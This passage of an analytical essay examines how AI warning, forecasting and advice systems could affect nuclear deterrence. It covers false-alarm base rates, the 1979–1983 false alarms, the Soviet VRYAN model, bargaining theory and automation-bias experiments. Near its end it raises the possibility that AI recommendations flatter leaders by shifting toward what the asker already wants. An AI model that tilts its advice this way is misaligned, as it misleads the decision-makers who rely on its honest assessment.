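The difference in feedback is the hardest to overcome. An officer who uses a targeting system every day can learn when it fails, if someone checks the results. Heads of government rarely decide whether to go to war. A leader who attacks finds out whether the opponent retaliates, but one who holds back because an AI system put the risk at 40% never learns whether that figure was right. Forecasts of success are therefore easier to check than forecasts of retaliation for attacks that never happened. Leaders may come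 to trust the machine's estimate of success (p) because of its record, while having almost no record by which to judge its estimate of retaliation (r).

Nobody can require a president to take training on automation bias, so most of the available remedies apply to the staff. They can label advice that came from a machine and state how well the machine has performed on similar questions. They can also ask the leader to estimate the enemy's response before showing the machine's estimate, as the experimenters did. The leader could then compare the two, although a leader who has already committed to an estimate may find it harder to accept a better one.

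## AI threat assessments and the fear of being attacked first

No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so nobody knows how well a warning system would perform in one, and a leader who receives a warning has no record to judge it by. The warning alone can defeat deterrence by making the leader fear being attacked first. Whether AI makes this more or less likely depends on how a satellite signal leads a leader to believe an attack is coming, and on who can catch a mistake along the way.

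### From sensor to leader

The American warning system is the best documented, though much of it is secret. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) reconstruct it from open sources in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, ground radars track objects in flight, and aircraft fill gaps in the coverage. Software generates an alert only when the signals cross a preset threshold and at least two independent types of sensor have detected the threat. Command centres then combine the data, and officials check it against other sources before anyone briefs the country's leaders.

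| Stage | How an error can enter | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor registers something harmless as a missile | Operators of a different type of sensor |
| Fusion | Software counts one signal twice, or mixes test data with real data | Duty officers who can still see each sensor's data |
| Assessment | A model or an analyst starts from a wrong assumption and gives the wrong probability | Analysts who know the assumption and can challenge it |
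| Briefing | An official passes on the conclusion without the doubts | A leader or adviser who asks where it came from |

Saltini and colleagues expect the United States to use AI mainly for warning and decision support. Fusion software, which combines data from different sensors, could distinguish warheads from decoys and confirm or dismiss a threat sooner. But it could also remove a safeguard, because a duty officer who sees only a combined picture or a single probability can't check whether the satellite and radar data agree and has to trust the software.

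### What an alarm is worth

Most alarms about a very rare event are false, even when the system is very accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. In 100,000 situations there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give 999 false alarms in the 99,900 situations without an attack. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack.

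If a second system has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 999 false ones. When both systems raise the alarm, the chance of attack rises to about 91%. If the second system shows nothing, the chance falls back to about 1 in 1,000.

The benefit disappears quickly if some false alarms have a cause that affects both systems:

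| Share of false alarms that automatically set off both systems | Chance of attack when both give an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| One in ten | 47% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Two AI systems can make the same errors without their users noticing. They may take data from the same satellite or be built on the same commercial model. Developers also have no real attacks to train them on, so both systems may have learned from the same simulations.

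The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis had already raised the chance to 1 in 100, a single alarm raises it to 50%. If it was one in a million, even two independent alarms leave it below 1%. This starting figure is a judgement about the opponent's intentions, and no sensor can supply it. An official who tells a leader only that the system is "99% accurate" leaves it out, and the leader may conclude that the chance of attack is 99% when the right answer is 9%.

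The difference can determine whether a threat still deters. The leader in the earlier table values attacking at −40 and waiting at −20. Suppose a surprise attack would make waiting worse by 200. A 9% chance of attack lowers W, the value of waiting, to −38, and the leader still holds back. A 91% chance lowers it to about −200, and the leader strikes. If the two alarms came from the same error, the true chance was still 9%, and the leader has probably started a war when no attack was coming. The example assumes that striking first would prevent the enemy's attack, which is doubtful against a country with missile submarines at sea.

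### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same display appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified papers, calls that a distortion. It reports that software simulating an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display, and that NORAD could not reproduce the fault.

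The alarm ended when the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which had detected nothing. In a well-known account, Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was within a minute of calling Carter when an aide, William Odom, rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Odom's notes, since declassified, raise doubts about whether this happened that night, and Brzezinski may have confused two false alarms.

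Simulated data caused another false warning in March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* memo. During a test at a radar site not yet in service, the system mistook one simulated target for a real one, and NORAD convened a conference to assess how much confidence to place in the warning.

On 3 June, NORAD's routine messages about missile launches, which normally showed zero, began to show 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off further action. The same thing happened on 6 June. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip and poor message design. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that another fault could cause a false alert, but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible.

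The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because the error came from the warning satellites. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, received multiple warnings that American missiles had been launched (UPI, 2019). He correctly judged them false, and later explained that he would have expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles.

In 1979 and 1980, people compared the computer's output with the sensor data, while in 1983 Petrov compared the sensor's output with his idea of how a war would start. AI fusion software could make the first kind of check faster, although a simple program that compared outgoing messages with sensor data would have caught the June 1980 error. Petrov's check is harder to automate, and it is less dependable because an enemy might have chosen to begin with a few missiles.

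These successes are weak evidence that people will catch the next error. A safeguard that failed one time in five would still stop five alarms in a row about a third of the time. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms could have gone much worse during a serious crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. His argument is plausible because the same alarm is more believable when an attack already seems possible. The Union of Concerned Scientists similarly says that officers were sceptical from the start in 1979 because tensions were fairly low.

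None of these alarms led a head of government to a decision. They show only how watch officers and commanders behaved. Most of them could check other sensors or drew on long experience with the equipment, and a president who receives the warning last and has minutes to respond can do neither.

### VRYAN

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Its results reached the top Soviet leaders. Most of the public detail comes from the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the US government has since partly declassified.

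VRYAN compared the military, economic and political strength of the two superpowers rather than looking for missile launches. It used tens of thousands of weighted items that reflected what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered the data. The model fixed American power at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts thought 60 was enough to be safe from an American first strike and 70 would give a comfortable margin. Below 40, they would consider the Soviet Union dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

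KGB analysts treated a falling score as a warning only because they believed the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The score may have been reasonable. The Board cites American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war aims required. But Soviet weakness was not evidence that Washington intended to attack, and better data would not have corrected that faulty inference. In the table of errors above, VRYAN's error falls at the assessment stage, where no radar operator could contradict it.

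There is little declassified evidence of how the model affected Soviet leaders. Reports based on it reportedly went to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, once a month. The Board suspected that Politburo members found the model credible because almost all of them had trained as engineers. One partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board concluded that the model's influence on the Politburo's thinking "is not clear". It found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model's results or that the military had tied its own plans to them.

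The model's influence is also hard to separate from fears that leaders already had. Early in 1981 the KGB used the model to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing ground to the United States. That May, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He then ordered stations abroad to look for signs of an attack. Many senior KGB specialists on the United States had serious reservations about his views, and some field officers thought that arbitrary deadlines had led to badly designed instructions. By then, Andropov's fear was determining what information the KGB collected, and the agency was unlikely to report much that would calm him.

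Researchers have also disagreed about whether the Soviet fear was real. In 1984, American intelligence twice judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board rejected that conclusion, and a CIA history (1997) also found genuine fear more likely than a propaganda campaign. The National Security Archive, which has published many of the documents, concludes that there was both fear and propaganda. Historians still dispute how close the two sides came to war during the Able Archer exercise in November 1983.

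Earlier Soviet models may have had the opposite effect to VRYAN, which emphasised the danger of waiting. In an interview that The Black Vault describes, General Danilevich recalled that in the early 1970s Brezhnev and other Politburo members saw the results of secret computer models, which predicted catastrophic devastation from a nuclear war. Both these models and VRYAN reached the leadership as computer analysis, so the question that the designers chose to study probably mattered more than the use of a computer.

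### Fewer false alarms, more fear, or false comfort

AI could make missile warning safer by removing false alarms before they reach a leader. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare a launch's heat signature with earlier ones, or notice that a sensor was malfunctioning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* points out that better analysis might also give leaders more time.

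Suppose a filter cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 1% to 0.1%, while alarms still sounded for 99% of attacks. Each alarm would then mean a 50% chance of attack instead of 9%, and leaders would be right to take it more seriously. But if the false-alarm rate returned to 1% in a crisis, leaders would believe the chance of attack was 50% when the evidence supported only 9%. A long record of success could also leave users less prepared for the filter to fail, as it can with other reliable aids.

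More sensitive warning systems can also turn an opponent's threats into provocations, as in the earlier case of missiles moved closer to the border. Suppose an opponent raises its alert level before 90% of attacks, but also in 30% of the crises in which it only wants to deter. An AI system that notices the alert should triple its estimate of the odds of attack, raising a 5% chance to about 14%.

For the leader in the earlier example, that lowers the value of waiting from −30 to −47, which is below the value of attacking, −40. Deterrence still holds if the alert also raises the perceived chance of retaliation from 0.30 to about 0.33. But a leader who already believed the threat may not revise that estimate. In that case the alert only increases the leader's fear of being attacked first, and the leader attacks.

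Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, makes a broader version of this argument. He argues that AI could speed up the cycle of fear and reaction in a security dilemma, where one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack. His article is theoretical, and VRYAN is the closest thing to a historical test. The 1983 Able Archer exercise shows that people can break the cycle. When parts of the Soviet armed forces went on unusual alert during the exercise, the American officers in charge did nothing in response. The Board thought the officers had made the right choice, but on instinct, because nobody had told them how frightened Moscow might be.

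AI can also err in the other direction, by failing to predict war because war is rare. In the original example, software that never gave an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time, while the system that detects nearly every attack would be right only 99% of the time. Developers who judged the two by overall accuracy would choose the useless one. A model trained on decades of exercises and crises that ended peacefully could similarly learn to give an alarm rarely or never.

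Human analysts can also offer false comfort. The estimates of 1984 reassured President Reagan that Moscow did not really fear an attack. In criticising them, the Board observed that the safest prediction "is always that tomorrow will be like today". False comfort can lead a government to keep frightening an opponent who might strike first, though it does not tempt the government's own leader to do so. The Board argued that if Soviet leaders were afraid and Washington wrongly denied it, provocative exercises could have unintentionally raised the risk of war.

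The Board's remedy was for intelligence agencies to set out each plausible explanation and rate both how likely it is and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. This format would suit an AI system's output as well as an analyst's. After a single alarm, a leader would see a 9% chance of a real attack, with the harm that could follow from ignoring it, and a 91% chance of a false alarm, with the harm that could follow from striking in response. An alert level or a single probability gives only part of this information.

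### Human control and fail-safe reviews

Governments disclose little about how much AI their nuclear warning systems already use. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission of interpreting large streams of data, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association. Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Both statements could be true, because AI that interprets intelligence can influence a nuclear decision without being part of the launch system.

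Researchers disagree more about the balance of risks than about whether a machine should launch weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that people keep the critical decisions. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, is more wary, warning that combining many sources of data may give leaders false confidence in what they know. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he adds that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so nobody can fully test such software before relying on it.

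The nuclear powers' pledges of human control cover different parts of the process leading to nuclear use. The Biden–Xi statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France and the United States made a broader pledge in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and assessment, and the United States used it again in a 2026 report on its treaty obligations. Russia promised in its report that year that human judgement would play a decisive role.

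The UN General Assembly tried to turn these promises into a common standard in December 2025. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Its concerns include hallucinations and distorted decision-making. The committee approved the draft by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among those opposed. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

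None of these commitments sets a maximum rate of false alarms, requires warning systems to have independent errors, or guarantees that a duty officer can see the original sensor data. Kimball complains in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that "human in the loop" still has no agreed definition and no way to enforce one. He proposes "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking a step towards nuclear use without human approval and keep warning software physically disconnected from launch systems. These would prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but a leader could still order a launch after believing a false warning, which AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers the more realistic danger.

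Fail-safe reviews could cover earlier steps in the chain. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of whether a country's nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In September 2026 Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that every nuclear-armed country needs a new round of reviews that takes account of AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but she doubts that either assumption still holds.

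Careful reviewers could find the shared data source or the missing radar display. They might still have approved VRYAN, which had no known malfunction and calculated what its designers intended. To catch that kind of error, reviewers would have to question the assumptions about the enemy built into the software, and a government that already fears attack may not want them to.

Each government can also review only its own systems, but its safety depends on its opponent's systems too. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to an international body on how they use AI in nuclear command. The UN resolution asked these states only to share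 information voluntarily, and none of the nuclear weapon states voted for it.

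## Forecasts of victory and of the enemy's response

A leader who doesn't fear attack may still start a war because it looks winnable and the enemy seems unlikely to retaliate. AI can forecast both success (p) and retaliation (r). How these forecasts affect deterrence depends on how predictable an enemy's behaviour is and how much leaders trust forecasts they can't check.

### Prediction and judgment

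In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. For example, an AI system may predict rain, but a person must decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella (*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, The National Interest).

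In the condition for deterrence, p and r are predictions, while the value of victory and the harm from retaliation are judgments. The value of waiting is part prediction and part judgment. Two leaders who believe the same forecast of a 10% chance of losing a city can make opposite decisions because they value the city differently.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. They expect AI's usefulness in war to vary with the data and the difficulty of the judgment:

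| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Logistics and administration: machines have the advantage | Targeting errors: automation is risky |
| Difficult judgment | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together | Strategy and command: people have the advantage |

Much of the work of predicting military success is intelligence and planning, because a military can count aircraft, test missiles and hold exercises. Predicting the enemy's response is part of strategy and command. AI has improved enormously since 2020, but there are still few nuclear crises for it to learn from.

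Unlike the weather, an enemy can also react to being predicted. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to "change the problem" once AI becomes good at solving it. A model might correctly forecast that an air force will destroy a country's missile bases, but the country might then retaliate by closing a shipping lane or attacking an ally. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, partly because adversaries can corrupt the data.

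### Why accurate forecasts could prevent wars

The case for AI forecasting draws on a theory of why wars happen. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to agree on its likely result beforehand. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of the $100 can give both that much.

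With these costs, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140%. An imperfect forecast could therefore prevent a war if it brought the total down to that level.

Fearon gives three reasons why leaders might disagree about who would win. Nationalism can bias them, their analysts can draw different conclusions from the same complicated facts, and each side keeps secrets. AI could plausibly reduce bias and help with complicated facts, but it would have a harder time with secrets. If it gives each government a clearer view of its own hidden strengths but not of the enemy's, both could become more confident of winning.

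Satellites offer some evidence about what happens when secrets become harder to keep. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites research by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke (2021), who found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in disputes with high casualties. States that can afford satellites differ from others in many ways, so the satellites may not be the reason. The essay expresses doubt that AI prediction would have the same effect, because states would find new ways to create uncertainty. Satellites can also show that a government has missiles, but not whether it is willing to use them.

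Uncertainty about resolve, a side's willingness to endure losses rather than give way, can cause war even when both sides agree about who would win. Fearon shows that a leader who doesn't know an opponent's resolve will often make demands large enough to risk war.

Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and the leader would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. A resolute opponent, who would lose 10 by fighting, will accept a demand for up to 60. An irresolute one, who would lose 40, will accept a demand for up to 90. Either opponent would therefore accept a demand for 60, but a demand for 90 leads to war if the opponent is resolute. Demanding 90 still gives the leader more on average whenever the chance that the opponent is resolute is below 50%.

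Now give the leader an AI model that identifies the type of opponent correctly 80% of the time.

| Chance that the opponent is resolute | Chance of war without the model | Chance of war with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 6% |
| 60% | 0% | 12% |

In the top row, the leader would have gambled without the model, which usually warns the leader when the opponent is resolute. In the bottom row, the leader would have played safe without the model, which sometimes wrongly indicates that the opponent is not resolute. The leader does better on average with the model in both rows, so using it is reasonable even where it makes war more likely. Raising the model's accuracy to 95% would reduce the 12% to 3%, but only a perfect model would bring it back to zero.

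Better forecasts can therefore prevent wars between leaders who were already gambling, but they can also cause wars when a leader had been careful because they didn't know enough. People who assume that uncertainty always makes war more likely can easily miss the second effect.

Some wars have causes that an accurate forecast can't remove. Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't always commit to keeping a bargain. A declining power may fear that a rising one will break any promise once it is strong enough, and a reliable forecast of the decline would make waiting look worse. Leaders may also gain from a war their country loses. A reader's comment on *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* gives the example of a dictator who goes to war to suppress dissent at home. Such a dictator could attack even if he believed a forecast of defeat.

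### Using AI to explore escalation

Supporters of AI forecasting want it to cover the enemy's response as well as the first battle. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposes a model of Chinese decision-making that includes profiles of individual leaders, China's likely objectives and how much each side has at stake. He imagines asking it what would happen if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons:

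| China's response | Peters's illustrative forecast |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

The numbers are hypothetical, and Peters wants commanders to treat such a forecast as only one input. But it would correct a serious omission by showing a 12% chance of a nuclear response to planners who had thought only about whether they could destroy the base. If they believed the forecast, it would strengthen deterrence.

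Leo Keay makes a more modest proposal in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He uses language models to explore how a crisis might develop, and says they should not be judged by how well they predict. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then has it weigh escalation against restraint. His scenarios include a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and he runs them hundreds of times under different conditions.

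In Keay's simulations, nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose a regional conventional war, well before its national survival was in doubt. Nuclear use was usually limited, and decisive victories were rare. Keay reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people, which he takes as corroboration. But he had given the model insights from wargames, so some of the agreement may come from those insights.

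Repeating a simulation also makes its results look more certain than they are. If a nuclear attack occurred in 10% of 500 runs, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But that margin only covers uncertainty about how the software behaves in the scenario, and the Chinese leadership might behave differently.

Exploring possible outcomes is less demanding than forecasting, because a simulation can reveal an overlooked danger even if it gets the probability wrong. If an enemy in one run retaliates against undersea cables, planners can ask experts whether that is realistic and protect the cables if it is. But if a leader treats the frequency of outcomes across runs as a forecast, Keay's finding that nuclear use usually stayed limited could make a limited nuclear war look like a manageable risk. Keay warns against overconfidence in simple models of war and says that AI won't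 remove the uncertainty.

### Imagined futures and precise percentages

Strategists usually distinguish forecasting, which estimates what is likely, from foresight, which imagines a range of futures to prepare for surprises. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, James Johnson (2026) argues that generative AI blurs the two. He uses the term "synthetic foresight" for AI simulations of an adversary's intentions, paths of escalation and imagined futures. These simulations could lead leaders to see unlikely routes to nuclear war as normal or read hostile intent into ambiguous moves. Each side could also react to its own simulations in ways that confirm the other's fears.

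In one of his fictional scenarios, an American system puts the chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa at 82%, and American forces raise their alert level. A Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91%, and China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system treats the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95%.

The last step, from 82% to 95%, was too large. It roughly quadruples the odds of an attack, which makes sense only if China would be four times as likely to mobilise when planning an attack as when not. But the American alert had given China a reason to mobilise in either case, so the mobilisation was much weaker evidence than the system assumed. An adviser could catch this mistake by asking whether the enemy's latest move was a response to a move by the adviser's own side.

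Johnson wrote his scenarios with the help of language models, including ChatGPT. The scenarios show how a feedback loop could work but are not evidence of how often one would occur. Vivid simulations might instead frighten leaders into restraint, as early Soviet models of nuclear devastation may have done.

Syed Ali Abbas of CISS, a strategic studies centre in Islamabad, describes a "confidence-uncertainty paradox". AI can turn fragmentary intelligence into rankings, probabilities and recommended actions, so leaders overestimate how much uncertainty they have resolved. Abbas fears that leaders will trust a forecast of the enemy's response as much as a calculation of the damage from their own strike, and conclude that they can control escalation. That would weaken the restraint that comes from not knowing what an enemy will do.

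His argument needs qualifying, because percentages can also make uncertainty clearer. Peters's hypothetical forecast expresses more doubt than an adviser's flat prediction of an attack on Guam, but it leaves out the quality of the evidence. A 10% risk calculated from thousands of similar cases and a guessed 10% risk look identical on a briefing slide, but a leader should be much more willing to revise the guess.

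### Confidence and the choice to attack

AI advice could make leaders more likely to attack if it makes them more confident of success. Dominic Johnson and colleagues published an early test of the link between confidence and attack in 2006, using computer-linked wargames in which people played political leaders in a dispute. Men, but not women, overestimated their chances of success. More overconfident players were also more likely to attack.

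People in a competitive game may attack because they want to win it, so Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) used more realistic crises in a later experiment, *Dead Certain*. They asked 130 men at a Californian university, mostly students, to act as US president in a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible Latin American coup. In each crisis the men chose between some form of concession, negotiation and military action, then rated how likely their choice was to succeed. Those who were more confident in their choices tended to have chosen more aggressive policies.

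The result fits the idea that a higher p encourages attack, but it doesn't show which caused the other. The researchers did not vary anyone's confidence, and participants who had chosen force may have then convinced themselves it would work. The researchers also couldn't tell whether anyone was overconfident, because a hypothetical policy has no real outcome. A better test for AI would randomly assign players forecasts with different chances of success and also vary the opponent's threat. This would show whether an optimistic forecast makes players attack more often, and whether it makes them less responsive to the threat.

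An overconfident government may not always benefit from having its overconfidence corrected. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011) describes a computer simulation of competing states in which overconfidence could be an advantage. A government that has done well by being bold may see little reason to buy a model that advises caution.

### When an AI system sounds certain

The confidence attached to a forecast can also affect a leader. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to discount an overconfident machine. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI system's answer about which colour was most common and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so looking carefully didn't help. The experimenters set the system to be "correct" half the time, and its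 confidence was the only useful clue.

| | Wrong answers accepted, first 10 trials | Wrong answers accepted, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence | 48% | 18% |
| Overconfident | 62% | 19% |
| Higher confidence when wrong | 68% | 35% |

Participants took about nine minutes to learn to allow for simple overconfidence, but they received feedback after every answer. Leaders rarely get any feedback, so their situation is closer to the first column than the second.

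The last row may be the most relevant to deterrence. In that condition, 44% of participants never learned to use the confidence scores properly. A real model could behave similarly if an enemy imitated a familiar pattern, such as an annual exercise, before doing something new. The model would then be most confident in the cases the enemy had designed to mislead it.

Other experiments disagree about how much stated confidence matters. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) felt surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter point on a seven-point scale. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and the quality of its explanations affected the result. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which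 a model's stated and observed accuracy influenced trust more than the confidence it attached to each prediction.

A long explanation may be as persuasive as a number. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI-written strategic assessment could have the same effect on a leader, since language models can produce pages of fluent reasoning about an enemy as easily as a sentence.

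These were low-stakes tasks, and heads of government may differ in how they react. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), James Johnson argues that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will treat machine advice differently from leaders committed to a doctrine. If so, the same forecast might make one president hesitate and another more certain, and an experiment's average result would not describe either of them.

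### Bluffs and real threats

Leaders have good reasons to misrepresent their willingness to fight. Fearon notes that a state may exaggerate it to win concessions or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. One difficulty with German leaders asking Britain and Russia in 1914 what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, he argues, is that the Germans would have had little reason to believe the answers. In his model, if making a statement carries no penalty, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears.

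Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute warns that Chinese or North Korean planners might discount American words and signals if they believed AI could predict what Washington would do. He thinks the effect would depend on the data. With an accurate model, planners might see that the danger of war is real, but a poor one might lead them to mistake a genuine threat for a bluff.

In the earlier example, when 60% of opponents are resolute and the model is right 80% of the time, 27% of the opponents it identifies as irresolute would fight. Suppose the leader would now lose 1,000 from war instead of 20. A leader who remembers the 27% will be deterred and make the safe demand, because the larger demand is worth the risk only if the chance of error is below about 3%. A leader who treats the same model's answer as fact will not be deterred. That leader will make the larger demand and face a 27% chance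 of war.

If a model helps a leader see through an empty threat, the leader's estimate of retaliation becomes more accurate, but an attack that the bluff would have prevented may go ahead. A model that judges resolve accurately would make its user easier to deter with real threats and harder to deter with bluffs. That could still make war more likely, since some countries may be safe today only because nobody is sure whether their allies would fight for them.

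The opponent may also not have decided yet whether to fight. Britain's cabinet was still divided over this in the last days of July 1914, so even a perfect reading of every minister's mind would have shown disagreement. Germany largely ended that disagreement itself by invading Belgium. If a leader asks a model for the intention of a government this divided, the model can only estimate how the debate might end.

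### Simulated foreign leaders

The CIA already uses AI to imitate foreign leaders. According to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, the agency spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. It assists with the agency's long-standing work of profiling leaders to help predict what they will do. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the chatbot had gone into use. The report gives no figures for its accuracy and no indication of whether its answers have reached a president.

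Mulchandani had earlier been cautious about generative AI. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that analysts must be able to establish "with absolute certainty" where information comes from. That is difficult with a simulated leader, because a sentence in its answer might reflect an intercepted conversation, a newspaper profile or general patterns the software has learned about how autocrats talk.

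Public speeches are a particular problem as training data because leaders use them to influence opponents. A chatbot trained mainly on speeches would tend to repeat the threats that the leader it imitates wants others to believe. If an analyst asked whether a threat was genuine, the chatbot might present a bluff as the leader's private view.

Testing these models is hard because serious crises are rare. Suppose a model put the chance of nuclear use in a certain kind of crisis at 2%, and 30 such crises then passed without it. If the true chance were 5%, there would still be a 21% probability of that result, so it would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. The difference between 2% and 5% could determine whether a leader decides to attack.

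Tests on past crises may be unreliable because a model's training data probably include accounts of how those crises ended. These accounts are difficult to remove, since later writing about a leader often reflects what happened. A more reliable test would be to record the model's forecasts of decisions that leaders make often, such as whether to expel diplomats, postpone an exercise or answer new sanctions, before they make them. Agencies could score hundreds of these forecasts in a few years and compare the model with their own analysts. The comparison matters because analysts also have few nuclear crises to test their forecasts against, and Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use a model that predicted better.

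Agencies could also build a model of an allied leader who agreed to help. That leader's staff could then check whether the model had given the right reasons as well as the right decision, which is rarely possible with an enemy. Success would still be limited evidence that the model could predict decisions in a crisis, when a leader may be exhausted, frightened or misinformed. Briefers should therefore state how many comparable decisions the model has predicted and how many it got right. If the forecast is about a nuclear response to a conventional attack, they would also have to state that no government has ever responded that way.

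## Whether AI recommendations favour force or flatter the leader

A forecast leaves the leader to decide what to do, but a recommendation combines estimates of success (p) and retaliation (r) with a judgement of how much victory, losses and waiting are worth. A leader who follows it accepts both the estimates and the judgement. An opponent's threat can deter such a leader only by changing the AI system's advice, so it would fail if the system advised attack however credible the threat became.

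AI advice could favour force or restraint regardless of who asks, or it could shift towards what the person asking already wants. Most of the evidence on the first possibility comes from simulated crises in which language models make decisions by themselves. These simulations suggest what advice a leader might receive, but only experiments with people can show how people would respond to it.

### The wargames of 2024

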